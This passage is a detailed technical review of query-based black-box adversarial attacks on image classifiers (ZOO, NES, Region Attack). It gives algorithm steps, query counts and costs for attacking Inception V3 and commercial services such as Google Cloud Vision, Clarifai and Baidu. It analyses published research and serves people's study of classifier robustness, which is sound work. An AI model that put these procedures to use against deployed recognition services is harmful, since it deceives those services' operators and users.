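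Such a poor estimate is still useful because it takes so few queries. If the score is close to linear, a signed step along the estimate raises the score by about 1% as much as a step along the true gradient. About a hundred of these steps would match one step along the true gradient, using some 5,000 queries instead of 536,406. The real advantage is smaller because this calculation ignores the bound, which blocks pixels that have drifted to their limits. Momentum is added because errors from different steps tend to cancel if the gradient changes slowly.

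The attack by Tu and colleagues provides a fairly direct test. It measured a single random direction per step, over the same reduced image and with the same enlargement as ZOO. It succeeded on all 50 photographs after a mean of 14,229 queries, compared with ZOO's 2.2 million. Its first successful images were about three times as far from the originals as ZOO's, so part of the reduction in queries came from accepting larger changes, but this is unlikely to explain a reduction by a factor of more than 150.

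In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how many of the gradient's signs an attacker has to get right. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly, chose the rest at random and took one step with a bound of 0.05. This caused the classifier to mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The result shows that a rough gradient can be enough for an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts. But about half of the random signs were also right by chance, so about 60% were correct in total, far more than a single NES estimate achieves.

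The same paper proves that NES comes very close to the least-squares estimate, the shortest gradient that agrees with all the measurements. An attacker can do little better with the same number of measurements without prior knowledge about the gradient, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Later "bandit" attacks use such knowledge to save queries.

The size of the noise, σ, causes a separate error. If σ is large, the attacker measures the average slope over too wide an area. If it is very small, rounding or random variation in the scores can hide the difference between the two copies. Defenders can add random variation on purpose, and *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that randomizing a model's outputs made both ZOO and the NES attack fail.

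### Results on ImageNet photographs

The full-score attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class and a limit of one million queries. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps at 50 queries per gradient estimate.

An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reported a mean of 24,780 queries at the same success rate. If the two sets of runs are comparable, a minority of hard cases used far more queries than the typical one. An attacker who cares about one particular target could easily face one of these hard cases.

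Ilyas and colleagues claim that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO. They did not run the two attacks side by side, because ZOO limits the straight-line distance from the photograph and theirs limits the change to each pixel value. Tu and colleagues measured a mean of 2.2 million queries for ZOO, about 90 times the NES mean, which is near the bottom of the claimed range. Newer attacks need fewer queries than NES, as the bandit attacks already did in 2018.

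The 2017 version also covers CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, about 87 times fewer than Inception V3 takes. The attack needed a mean of 4,910 queries there, only five times fewer than on Inception V3. The network and the number of classes also differed, among other things, but the number of queries clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of pixel values, the way it does when estimating the full gradient one coordinate at a time. A likely reason is that an L∞ bound limits each value separately, so a larger image allows a larger total change.

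Making images that kept the target label when rotated took many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues made ten images meant to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, with the bound doubled to 0.1. On average, 95.7% of random rotations received the target label, but the images took a mean of 3.78 million queries each. Physical attacks, such as the one on a face lock, may also need many more queries.

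### When the classifier returns only a few scores

NES needs the target's score for every noisy copy, which is why the partial-information attack starts from a photograph of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues then gradually turn that photograph into the source photograph. To make a picture of skiers that the classifier calls "dog", they start with a dog and proceed as follows:

1. Clip the dog photograph so that no value differs from the skiing photograph by more than 0.5.
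2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and take a step that raises it.
3. If "dog" has dropped off the returned list, try a shorter step. If even a very short step fails, loosen the bound slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise tighten the bound by 0.001 and return to step 2. Stop once the bound is 0.05 and "dog" is the top label.

The picture looks more and more like the skiers, while "dog" stays on the list. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 reductions. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is 22,500 queries, not counting failed steps, or almost half the median of 49,624 when the classifier returned only the top label and its score. The 2017 version, which had access to the top ten scores, succeeded on 95.5% of images with a mean of 104,342 queries.

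The label-only attack works the same way, except that it estimates the score from labels. It classifies 50 slightly and randomly changed copies of the current image and counts how many keep the target label. If most do, the image is probably well inside the target's region, so the count can replace the missing score. Each score now takes 50 queries instead of one, which is consistent with the reported median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times the median for the attack that used the top score.

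### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues used the skiing photograph in what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service did not publish its list of labels, returned a different number of labels from image to image, and gave scores that were neither probabilities nor logits. The labels it returned for the original photograph did not include "dog".

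They started from a photograph of a dog, allowed a final bound of 0.1, twice the usual one, and produced an image that looked like the skiers. The service's top label was "dog" at 91%, but it also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so the attack had added the "dog" label without removing the labels for the original scene. The scores do not have to add up to 100%, so a high score for "dog" did not require a lower one for "snow".

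Ilyas and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, lowering the highest score among all gun-related labels until the original class disappeared from the results. The two attacks show that gradient estimation can work on a commercial service with unfamiliar scores. The paper presents only one image for each attack and gives no query counts, so we can't tell from it how often the method works or how many queries it needs.

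### The photographs these attacks relied on

ZOO and the full-score NES attack started from a natural photograph of the source class and had to keep the altered image close to it. The partial-information and label-only attacks also needed a photograph of the target class.

Estimating the gradient requires neither photograph, because the NES formula works at any image for which the classifier returns the target's score, including a uniform gray one. When all 1,000 scores are available, an attacker can estimate a gradient even for the lowest-ranked class. In 2018, Du and colleagues based Region Attack on the possibility of estimating gradients without a photograph.

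## 2018: Region Attack, from a gray image with a repeated patch

Region Attack uses the same NES gradient estimate and signed steps that Ilyas and colleagues used on photographs, but drops the perturbation bound and adds momentum to steady the steps. Du and colleagues start from a gray image and search for one small patch, which the program copies across the whole image. The main form of the attack needs access to the classifier's output scores.

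### The algorithm in order

1. Set every pixel value to 0.5, which is 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
2. Choose the height and width of the patch. All the experiments use squares, most often 64 by 64 pixels.
3. Draw random noise for one patch and repeat it until it covers the image.
4. Send the classifier the current image with this noise added, then the current image with the noise subtracted, and read the target's score for both.
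5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new noise until the batch is complete, then use the NES formula to estimate the gradient for the patch.
6. Average this estimate with the earlier ones (momentum).
7. Move every value in the patch up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the average, and make the same change in every copy.
8. Clip any value that has gone below 0 or above 1.
9. Send the new image. If the top label is the target, stop. Otherwise return to step 3, up to a maximum number of rounds.

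Every copy of the patch changes in the same way, so the image is always gray plus one repeated pattern. Step 8 is the only limit on how much a pixel's value can change.

The attack raises the target's score s directly. ZOO needed a logarithm to make progress when that score was tiny, but the logarithm makes almost no difference with signed steps. The slope of log s is the slope of s divided by s, and since s is positive, the two slopes have the same sign at every pixel.

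Du and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution by default. The method also works with other distributions if the attacker can differentiate their log-density. They give a version for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak. The derivative of its log-density depends only on the sign of the noise, so the estimate becomes the average of s(x + bu) sign(u) / b, where b sets the size of the noise.

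The paper does not give the batch size, step size or noise size for its main experiments. Region Attack may have kept the values Ilyas and colleagues used, which were 50 noisy images per estimate, steps of 0.01 and noise of 0.001. The smallest query count Du and colleagues mention is 51, which would fit a batch of 50 plus one query to check the label. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to look for the exact settings in the code Du and colleagues released.

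Noise of 0.001 would also be too small for an attacker who has to send ordinary image files. These usually store each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding would remove the noise from about 95% of the values in the gray image.

### The argument for gray

According to Du and colleagues, the pixels of a photograph differ greatly in how much they affect the classifier's output, and attackers use many queries to find the ones that matter. The pixels in a gray image all have the same value, so they should matter about equally. Each can also move equally far towards black or white.

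Pixels with equal values can have different slopes. In the earlier two-pixel example, both pixels had the value 0.5, but one had a slope of 0.3 and the other −0.1. If all the slopes in a gray image were equal, the only useful change would be to brighten or darken the whole picture, and the attack would never produce any texture.

Even if the pixels did matter about equally, it is hard to see how this would save an NES attack many queries. With n noise patterns, the random error in each estimated slope is about ‖∇s‖/√n, where ‖∇s‖ is the straight-line length of the true gradient. The chance of getting the sign of slope number i right exceeds the chance of getting it wrong by only about 0.8 √n |∇sᵢ| / ‖∇s‖. Multiplying this difference by the change in score from moving that pixel value, η|∇sᵢ|, and adding up over all the values gives

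expected rise in score ≈ 0.8 η √n ‖∇s‖

for one signed step of size η, if the score is close to linear. The rise depends on the length of the gradient, however evenly or unevenly the slopes divide it among the pixels. NES never finds out which pixels matter most, so a gray image can't save it that work. The argument suits ZOO better, because ZOO measures pixel values one at a time.

The extra room to move is an advantage, but probably a small one. In the fastest runs on all 1,000 targets, the pixel value that moved furthest ended only about 0.17 from gray on average. In an attack that started from a photograph, changes of that size would reach the limits of the pixel range only where the photograph was already very dark or very bright.

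A better reason for starting from gray is that the image contains no object whose evidence the attack has to overcome. It is unclear how much this helps. Du and colleagues also report satisfactory performance when starting from natural images "such as rocks and woods", but they give no figures. They left these pictures out because the target's texture was not clearly visible in them. A fair test would run the same targets from gray and from several photographs, all without a bound.

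### How the repeated patch works

Du and colleagues explain that they repeat a patch because developers generally want image classifiers to recognize an object wherever it appears and at different sizes. A small pattern that counts as evidence for "stingray" in one place should therefore also count in another. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that removing repeated motifs from evolved images often lowered the score slightly.

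Let x₀ be the gray image, z the patch written as a list of numbers, and T the operation that copies the patch across the image. The classifier receives

x = x₀ + Tz.

Changing one number in z changes the corresponding pixel value in every copy. By the chain rule, the slope for that number is the sum of the slopes of all its copies:

∂s/∂zⱼ = Σ ∂s/∂xᵢ, summed over every pixel value i that is a copy of zⱼ.

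In matrix notation, the gradient for the patch is Tᵀ∇s.

Take a 4 by 4 image with one value per pixel, covered by four copies of a 2 by 2 patch. The patch has four numbers, and each controls four of the sixteen pixels. Suppose the slopes, in hundredths, are as follows:

| Pixel in the patch | Slopes in its four copies | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3, 1, 2, −2 | 4 |
| Top right | −1, −2, −1, 0 | −4 |
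| Bottom left | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 2, 1, −3, 1 | 1 |

A signed step of 0.01 on the patch raises the score by 0.01 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.0013. An attacker who could move all sixteen pixels separately would gain 0.0023, because each pixel could follow its own slope. In the bottom right position, one copy with a slope of −3 cancels most of what the other three contribute.

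Repetition can lose all the information about the slopes. This happens if the score would rise with a brighter left half and an equally darker right half. Each number in the patch then has two copies with positive slopes and two with equal negative slopes, so all four sums are zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If the score would instead rise with vertical stripes one pixel wide, all the copies of each number have the same slope and repetition loses nothing.

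With exact slopes, then, repeating a patch can never beat changing each pixel separately. It can help only because the estimates are so noisy. The formula for the expected rise also holds for the patch, with ‖Tᵀ∇s‖ in place of ‖∇s‖, so the method with the longer gradient has the larger expected rise. In the example, the full gradient has a length of 6.7 and the patch gradient 7.0. If the estimates were as noisy as they are on a real image, the patch would do slightly better, even though it loses almost half the gain when the slopes are exact.

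If the slopes match across all the copies, the patch gradient is longer than the full gradient by a factor of the square root of the number of copies. If the slopes are unrelated, the two gradients are about the same length. Searching fewer numbers therefore speeds up the attack only if the slopes match more often than they would by chance.

### A 64-pixel patch on Inception V3

A 64 by 64 patch with three colour values per pixel has 12,288 numbers, compared with 268,203 for the whole image. Each number controls about 22 pixel values, so a step can raise the score by up to 4.7 times as much for the same number of queries. Du and colleagues found that the patch roughly halved the number of queries. The gain may have fallen short of the maximum because the best change to the patch differs between copies, or because restricting the image to repeated patterns offsets some of the gain.

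Inception V3's design gives a reason to expect fairly good agreement on a gray image, though Du and colleagues do not mention it. The network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and, near the end, averages the results over all positions. On a uniform image the filters receive the same input everywhere except near the edges, so the slopes in one area should resemble those in another. Slopes can still differ between neighbouring pixels, but because the network halves the resolution five times, their pattern should repeat about every 32 pixels.

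The experiments used patches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels, all multiples of 32. An image made of such patches keeps the same regularity, so the gradient should stay similar across the copies as the pattern develops. On a photograph, one copy might fall on sky and another on fur, and their gradients would probably be less similar. If this is right, repeating the patch saves more queries on a gray image than on a photograph, which would be a stronger argument for gray than the equal importance of pixels. Anyone with the network's weights could check this by computing the gradient at the gray image and comparing it across the copies.

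The copies do not fit the image exactly. Four 64-pixel patches cover 256 of the 299 pixels along each side, which leaves room for 16 whole patches in the middle and a border 21 or 22 pixels wide. Symmetric padding fills the border by mirroring the pixels next to it. For example, it extends the row 1 2 3 4 by two pixels on each side to 2 1 1 2 3 4 4 3. As a result, pixels near the corners of the patch appear 25 times in the image and those near its centre only 16 times. (The paper's own formula for the number of whole patches gives 21, which is more than fit in a square grid.)

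| Side of patch | Numbers to search | Whole copies | Average copies, with border | Largest gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 81 | 87.3 | 9.3 times |
| 64 | 12,288 | 16 | 21.8 | 4.7 times |
| 128 | 49,152 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.3 times |
| 256 | 196,608 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 times |

The last column is the square root of the average number of copies, and an attack reaches it only if all the copies agree. This value is higher for smaller patches, but a smaller patch also limits which images the attack can produce. With a one-pixel patch, the attacker would have only three numbers to search and could make only plain coloured rectangles, which the classifier would likely assign to few of the 1,000 classes. A 32-pixel patch can hold a texture but not a large shape, which some target classes may require.

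ZOO's 32 by 32 grid also had 3,072 numbers, but enlarging the grid spread each number over a broad, smooth area of the image. Copying a patch keeps fine detail but loses large-scale variation.

### Momentum with signed steps

Repeating a patch still leaves the gradient estimates very noisy. Momentum reduces the noise without extra queries, by reusing earlier estimates:

g(t) = m g(t−1) + (1 − m) ĝ(t)

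Here ĝ(t) is the new estimate, g(t) is the average that determines the signs, and m is the momentum factor, between 0 and 1. An estimate from k steps ago has the weight (1 − m)mᵏ. The latest three estimates have weights of 50%, 25% and 12.5% when m = 0.5, and 10%, 9% and 8.1% when m = 0.9. A common measure of the average's memory is 1/(1 − m), which is 2 steps for m = 0.5 and 10 steps for m = 0.9.

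*Rethinking SIGN Training* (2023), a paper on training neural networks, describes such an average as another way to get the benefit of a large batch. If the true gradient stayed constant, a momentum of 0.5 would eventually reduce the noise as much as a batch three times as large, and 0.9 as much as one 19 times as large. A momentum of 0.9 is also common. For example, it is the default for the NES attack in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy*.

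Du and colleagues nevertheless recommend a value around 0.5. They argue that with signed steps, a momentum of 0.9 would keep the search moving in the same direction without exploring new ones. A simple example without noise shows the problem. Suppose a pixel's slope has been +1 for a long time and then changes to −1, because the pixel has moved far enough. The average after k more steps is 2mᵏ − 1:

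| Steps since the change | Average with m = 0.5 | Average with m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.46 |
| 6 | −0.97 | 0.06 |
| 7 | −0.98 | −0.04 |

With m = 0.5, the pixel pauses for one step and then reverses direction. With m = 0.9, it first takes six more steps in the wrong direction. If each step were proportional to the average, those six steps would shrink and the pixel would overshoot by the equivalent of only 2.4 full steps. Signed steps stay the same length even when the average has fallen to 0.06, so a long memory makes the pixel overshoot further.

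If each step takes 51 queries, the attack also lasts only about 33 steps on average in its fastest setting (1,701 queries), so a memory of ten steps covers almost a third of it.

The momentum does not have to be exactly 0.5. In a small test by Du and colleagues, the number of queries fell as the momentum rose to about 0.7, then increased. In the example without noise, a factor of 0.7 also reverses the pixel's direction by the second step (0.7² is just under a half), and it reduces noise more than 0.5 does, which may be why it works about as well.

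Theory supports the general trade-off but does not give a value. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) analysed the same kind of update for training neural networks, and suggested that momentum trades random error against the bias from out-of-date gradients. For signed steps without momentum, they proved that the chance of a wrong sign is at most the noise in a slope divided by the slope's true size. For a 64-pixel patch and 25 noise patterns, the noise is about 22 times a typical slope, so the bound is about 22, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

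*Phases of Muon* (2026) quantifies one drawback of long memory in Muon, a neural network optimizer that uses a matrix version of signed steps. At a fixed step size, a momentum of 0.9 multiplied the constant behind Muon's "noise floor" (the error that remains once progress stops) by 3.26. The comparison with Region Attack is loose, because the attack stops as soon as the target class ranks first and may never get close to such a floor.

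To support using momentum in attacks, Du and colleagues cite *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). That paper's attack used exact white-box gradients, so momentum had no sampling noise to remove. Momentum was meant to stabilize the search direction and help the search escape poor local maxima. Untargeted attacks on Inception V3 succeeded 100% of the time with or without momentum, but momentum made the finished images more likely to fool other networks. With momentum, 48.8% of the images also fooled Inception V4, compared with 22.8% without it. This is good evidence that momentum improves transfer, but it does not show that momentum saves queries.

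Longer memory can work well with exact gradients. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports 99% success for both its attacks with a factor of 1.0, which gives all past gradients equal weight. It also reports that small factors left the search trapped in local minima. Region Attack could not use 1.0, because its formula would then multiply every new estimate by zero.

Dong and colleagues also divide each gradient by its size before adding it to the running total, because the sizes vary from step to step. Region Attack does not. While the target's score is small, its slopes grow roughly in proportion to the score, so recent estimates count for more than they would from the momentum factor alone. If the score rises by 20% per step, the relative weight of old estimates is multiplied by m/1.2 at each step. The memory then falls from 10 steps to 4 for m = 0.9, but only from 2 to 1.7 for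 m = 0.5. This makes 0.9 somewhat less harmful than in the example with constant slopes.

### Choosing the patch size by entropy

An attacker can fix the patch size in advance or spend some queries on a trial. Du and colleagues run the attack for a few steps with each candidate size and record all the class scores after every step. They then calculate

h = Σᵢ F(x)ᵢ log F(x)ᵢ

and choose the size with the largest value of

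Δh = h at the end of the trial − the lowest h during the trial.

They call h the entropy of the scores, but their formula leaves out the usual minus sign in front of the sum. Entropy measures how widely the scores spread over the classes. Without the minus sign, h is lowest when the scores are evenly spread and rises towards zero as they concentrate on one class.

The missing sign fits their description of what happens. They say that h first falls, as the attack weakens the classifier's original answer for the gray image, and then rises as the target becomes stronger. A case with three classes shows both stages:

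| Stage | Original class | Target | Other class | h as printed | Usual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.09 | 1.09 |
| End | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.64 |

With the printed formula, Δh is −0.64 − (−1.09) = 0.45, a high value for a trial that went well. If someone added only the minus sign, the lowest value would be the final one and Δh would be zero, so the method would reject the patch sizes that worked best.

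This measure does not show which class has taken over. If the scores in the last row were 0.8 for the other class and 0.1 for the target, Δh would still be 0.45. This may be uncommon because the attack pushes towards the target, but the target's score at the end of the trial would be a more direct measure and would require no extra queries. The paper does not compare the two measures.

The trial has a budget of 200 queries per attack, or 50 for each of the four patch sizes if divided equally. That is too few for even one step with a batch of 50, which takes 51 queries including the one to read the scores. Each size needs at least two steps, because after one step the final h is also the lowest and Δh is zero. Batches of ten would allow four steps per size, but the estimates would be noisier than in the attack itself. Choosing the patch size this way also requires the scores of all the classes,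 so an attacker who receives only the top few has to choose it some other way.

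## 2018: What Region Attack achieved on Inception V3 and two commercial services

Du and colleagues ran Region Attack 1,000 times on Inception V3, starting from the same gray image and targeting a different ImageNet class each time. They also ran ZOO and the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues from that image with the same target classes. They tested these two attacks with their usual limits on the change to the image (a distance penalty for ZOO, a bound of 0.05 for NES) and without them.

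| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 99.7% | 111,218 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| ZOO without penalty | 99.6% | 77,513 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| NES with bound | 100% | 3,948 | 7 | 13 |
| NES without bound | 100% | 3,770 | 9 | 43 |
| Region Attack, no momentum | 100% | 1,959 | 9 | 43 |
| Region Attack, momentum 0.4 | 100% | 1,701 | 12 | 43 |
| Region Attack, momentum 0.7 | 100% | 1,734 | 17 | 53 |

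All three Region Attack rows use a 64-pixel patch. The last two columns give the average change from gray in steps of 1/255, the smallest difference most image files store. The typical change is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

The averages count only successful attacks, but this can't change the ranking because ZOO missed just three targets with its penalty and four without it. The fastest version of Region Attack used 65 times fewer queries than ZOO with the penalty and 46 times fewer than ZOO without it.

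ZOO's images stayed much closer to gray, with a typical change of about one step, compared with 12 for Region Attack. Staying close to gray has no value in an input-free attack, so the two NES rows are more useful baselines.

### What each part contributed

Dropping the bound lowered the NES average by 4.5%, from 3,948 queries to 3,770. Repeating a 64-pixel patch cut that by 48%, to 1,959, and adding momentum cut it by a further 13%. Together, the three changes lowered the average by 57%.

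The first of these numbers is surprising because Du and colleagues open their paper by attributing high query counts largely to the requirement that the final image resemble the original. When the starting image was gray, that requirement made the attack almost no harder. NES reached all 1,000 classes without changing any pixel value by more than 13 out of 255.

The saving might have been larger with different settings. The NES code came from an attack that had to stay within 0.05 of a photograph, and at the published step size of 0.01, a pixel can reach that bound in five steps. An attacker with no bound could try larger steps, which would raise the expected gain per step in proportion to their size as long as the score is close to linear. Du and colleagues report no test of larger steps, so the 4.5% is what an attacker saves by removing the bound and changing nothing else.

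The patch may have reduced queries by more than 48%. Ilyas and colleagues describe their NES attack as using momentum, and Du and colleagues say they reused that implementation. If the NES rows used momentum, the step from 3,770 to 1,959 queries both added the patch and removed momentum. Comparing 3,770 with 1,701 queries, where both attacks would use momentum, gives a 55% reduction from the patch.

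Either figure is small compared with the 22-fold cut in the number of values to search. If queries had fallen in proportion, the attack would have needed about 170 queries on average. Even the largest possible gain per step, a factor of 4.7, would have lowered the average only to about 800.

### Easy and hard targets

The number of queries varied widely around these averages. Du and colleagues published the full distribution for the Region Attack run with a momentum of 0.7 and for NES without its bound. Region Attack reached 83.6% of the classes in fewer than 2,500 queries, compared with 31.8% for NES. The most common range for Region Attack was 500 to 1,000 queries, which covered 252 classes.

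With a budget of 2,500 queries, Region Attack would reach about 836 of the 1,000 classes and NES would reach about 318. Both would reach all 1,000 with a budget of 20,000, because the slowest attack in the comparison took 19,431 queries. The quickest took 51, which was probably a single step.

### How much the gray start saved

Every attack in the table started from gray, so the table cannot show how much the gray start itself helped. The closest evidence comes from NES attacks that started from photographs, on the same network and with the same bound of 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 queries for these attacks, almost three times the average of 3,948 from gray. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because a few hard targets can raise an average far above the median.

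*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reran the NES attack on 1,000 photographs, with random target classes and a limit of 100,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of them, with a median of 12,650 queries and an average of 16,284, which is 4.1 times the average when starting from gray. Ilyas and colleagues gave a mean of 24,780 in the 2017 version of their paper, which would make the ratio 6.3.

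| Starting image | NES with a bound of 0.05 | NES without a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 16,284 | No figure |
| Gray | 3,948 | 3,770 |

If this comparison holds, starting from a gray image reduced the number of queries by a factor of about four, and the patch reduced it by a factor of about two.

The comparison calls for caution because different groups ran the two experiments, and the 2019 rerun used settings adjusted to match the results Ilyas and colleagues had published. The rerun also used only photographs that the network already labelled correctly, and in many of these the network probably scores one class far above the target at the start. The gray figure comes from a single image, and a black, white or slightly brighter gray canvas might do better or worse.

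The most important result missing from the table is for an attack that starts from a photograph and has no bound. Such an attack could paint over a dog in the photograph, and it might need far fewer than 16,284 queries. If it needed only 4,000, an attacker could use any picture at hand, and starting from gray would have no special advantage. The trials with rocks and woods can't settle this because Du and colleagues gave no query counts for them.

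The gap is even larger for ZOO. Tu and colleagues measured a mean of 2.2 million queries when starting from photographs, 20 times the average of 111,218 when starting from gray with the penalty still in place. When Du and colleagues discuss removing the penalty, they mention a drop from more than two million queries to 77,513. But removing it explains only the 30% drop from 111,218 to 77,513. The rest must come from the starting image or from differences in how the two groups ran ZOO. A large benefit from starting with gray would at least fit ZOO's pixel-by-pixel search.

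### Patch size

Du and colleagues compared patch sizes using a momentum of 0.4 on the first 20 classes in ImageNet's list, which are seven fish and thirteen birds. They also ran two of the sizes on all 1,000 classes with a momentum of 0.7.

| Side of patch | Average queries, 20 classes | Average queries, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,344 | 2,941 |
| 64 | 1,012 | 1,734 |
| 128 | 1,408 | Not tested |
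| 256 | 2,297 | Not tested |
| Chosen by trial | 1,033 | 1,909 |

With a 64-pixel patch and the same momentum, attacks on the fish and bird classes took 1,012 queries, 40% fewer than the 1,701 for all classes. Scales and feathers are repeating textures, which may suit a repeated patch better than a distinctive shape such as a piano's, so the results on these 20 classes may not hold for the other 980.

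One class, tench (a fish), also distorts the result for the smallest patch, 32 pixels. Tench took about 6,000 queries, while the other 19 classes average about 1,100, close to the 64-pixel result. The 20 classes alone would be weak evidence that the 32-pixel patch is worse.

The run on all 1,000 classes is much more convincing. In that run, the 32-pixel patch needed 70% more queries than the 64-pixel one, even though it has a quarter as many values to search. It used only 22% fewer queries than NES on the full image without a bound, despite an 87-fold cut in dimension. Many classes probably need a pattern that doesn't fit well into 32 pixels.

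At the other end, a 256-pixel patch hardly repeats. Du and colleagues did not run NES separately on the 20 easy classes, but if these were 40% easier for NES too, it would need about 2,240 queries. The 256-pixel patch needed almost the same number, 2,297, as expected if the saving comes from repetition.

Choosing the size by trial never beat a fixed size of 64. On all 1,000 classes, it took 14% more queries with a momentum of 0.4 and 10% more with 0.7. The paper lists the trial's 200 queries in a separate column and doesn't state whether the averages include them, so the true difference may be larger.

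Du and colleagues recommend the trial for attackers who don't know a suitable size, and the results for the 20 classes support this. Picking one of the four sizes at random would take 1,515 queries on average. The trial would save about 480 queries if the reported average includes the trial's own queries, and about 280 if it doesn't. An attacker who has read the paper could skip the trial and use a size of 64, at least on Inception V3.

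### Momentum

The test that favoured a momentum of about 0.7 covered only 20 targets. On all 1,000 classes, a momentum of 0.4 needed 33 fewer queries than 0.7, or 2%. Query counts vary widely between targets, so a difference this small could be chance. The saving of 258 queries over no momentum is more credible. The attack without momentum also needed more queries on most of the 20 targets in the smaller test.

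The 2019 rerun of NES from photographs gives little support to the warning against a momentum of 0.9. It averaged 16,977 queries with a momentum of 0.5, 16,284 with 0.7 and 16,725 with 0.9, so 0.9 did slightly better than 0.5. The length of the attacks may explain why. At 51 queries per step, they averaged about 320 steps, compared with about 33 for Region Attack, so they had more time to recover from steps in the wrong direction.

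Momentum also moved the image further from gray, because pixels that keep moving in the same direction travel further than those that keep reversing. The typical change was 9 steps out of 255 without momentum, 12 with a factor of 0.4 and 17 with 0.7. This could be a drawback with a tight bound, but Region Attack has no bound.

### What the finished images contain

Du and colleagues report that the finished images show textures and edges of the target class. Their main example is a stingray image that took 735 queries. They did not test whether people could recognize anything in the images without being told the label. Given the dispute over whether people can decipher evolved fooling images, the researchers' own report of a resemblance is weak evidence.

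Most of the change in the images from unbounded NES may be noise. The largest change in these images is 4.6 times the typical change, and normally distributed noise would give a similar ratio, about 4.7 for 268,203 values. Noise like this would be expected if only slightly more than half the signs are right at each step, and there could still be a faint pattern beneath it. Repeating a patch makes a faint pattern easier to see because the viewer sees many copies of it.

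Region Attack also stops as soon as the target class ranks first. The paper reports no final scores for the 1,000 images, so some may have been classified as the target with low confidence. The 100% success rate therefore can't be compared with the median confidence that Nguyen and colleagues reported for their evolved images. An attacker who needed a high score would have to continue the attack with more queries.

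### When the service returns only the top few scores

On a service that returns only a few labels, the answer for a gray image may be "background" or "non-object", with the target missing from the list. Without a photograph of the target class to start from, Du and colleagues let the service's answers determine which targets are available:

1. Send the gray image and note its top label, for example "non-object".
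2. Estimate the gradient of that label's score and step in the opposite direction. Repeat until the label drops off the list.
3. Choose a target from the labels now on the list.
4. Raise the target's score, using shorter steps whenever a full step would push it off the list.
5. Stop when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

This procedure is targeted only in a limited sense, because the attacker chooses the class during the attack from the labels the service offers. That may be enough for someone who needs any valid label. Someone who needs a class that is not offered would have to raise the score of one that is and hope that the desired class appears. Du and colleagues did not test how often this works or how many queries it takes.

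The first test ran the top-few version of Region Attack on Inception V3, with access to the 20 highest scores. The target was "whistle", which ranked fifth for the unaltered gray image, so the attack could skip its first stage. With 40 noisy images per gradient estimate, a 64-pixel patch and a momentum of 0.1, "whistle" ranked first within 10,820 queries.

That is more than six times the average for the full-score attack, even though "whistle" started ahead of nearly every other class. The extra queries probably came from cautious settings. Du and colleagues say that they had to use small steps and little noise to keep the target in the top 20. At 41 queries per step, the attack took about 260 steps, compared with an average of 33 in the full-score setting. Missing information doesn't fully explain the difference, because as long as "whistle" stays in the top 20, each answer contains the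 one score that NES needs, as in the full-score attack. Du and colleagues give no full-score count for "whistle" itself, so it may also have been an unusually hard target.

The successful run used Laplace noise. With Gaussian noise, the attack had converged slowly and the score had fluctuated. Du and colleagues concluded that small Gaussian changes did not reveal a useful direction.

For a nearly linear score, theory predicts the opposite, that Laplace noise should need twice as many queries as Gaussian noise for equally accurate estimates. With n independent noise patterns, each added once and subtracted once, the variance of each estimated slope is about ‖∇s‖²/n for Gaussian noise and 2‖∇s‖²/n for Laplace noise, because standard Gaussian noise has a variance of 1 and standard Laplace noise has a variance of 2.

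The size of the noise may explain the better result. If both runs used the same scale setting, the Laplace noise was about 1.4 times as large as the Gaussian noise, which would help if the Gaussian noise was too small. A run with larger Gaussian noise would test this. The better result could also be due to chance, since Du and colleagues describe only one target.

### Clarifai and Baidu

Du and colleagues used Laplace noise and a momentum of 0.4 on two commercial services. Clarifai's food-detection service labels the foods in a picture. As in the Google test, its scores need not add up to 1 and the total number of labels was unknown. Suya and colleagues report that Clarifai's models return scores for up to 200 classes, so an attacker has many more possible targets than with a list of five.

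Clarifai labelled the unaltered gray image "vegetable" with a score of 87.7%, so the image fooled the service before the attack began. Du and colleagues chose "apple", the 13th label on the list, and raised its score to 90% with about 5,000 queries. At the price they quote, $1.20 per thousand queries, the attack cost about $6.

The other service, Baidu's animal-identification tool, returned five labels and did recognize that the gray image showed no animal. The attack had to go through both stages:

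| Stage | Queries in this stage | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-animal" drops out of the top five | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| "Purple heron" becomes the top label, with a score of 4.2% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| "Purple heron" reaches 24.3% | 3,000 | 6,900 |

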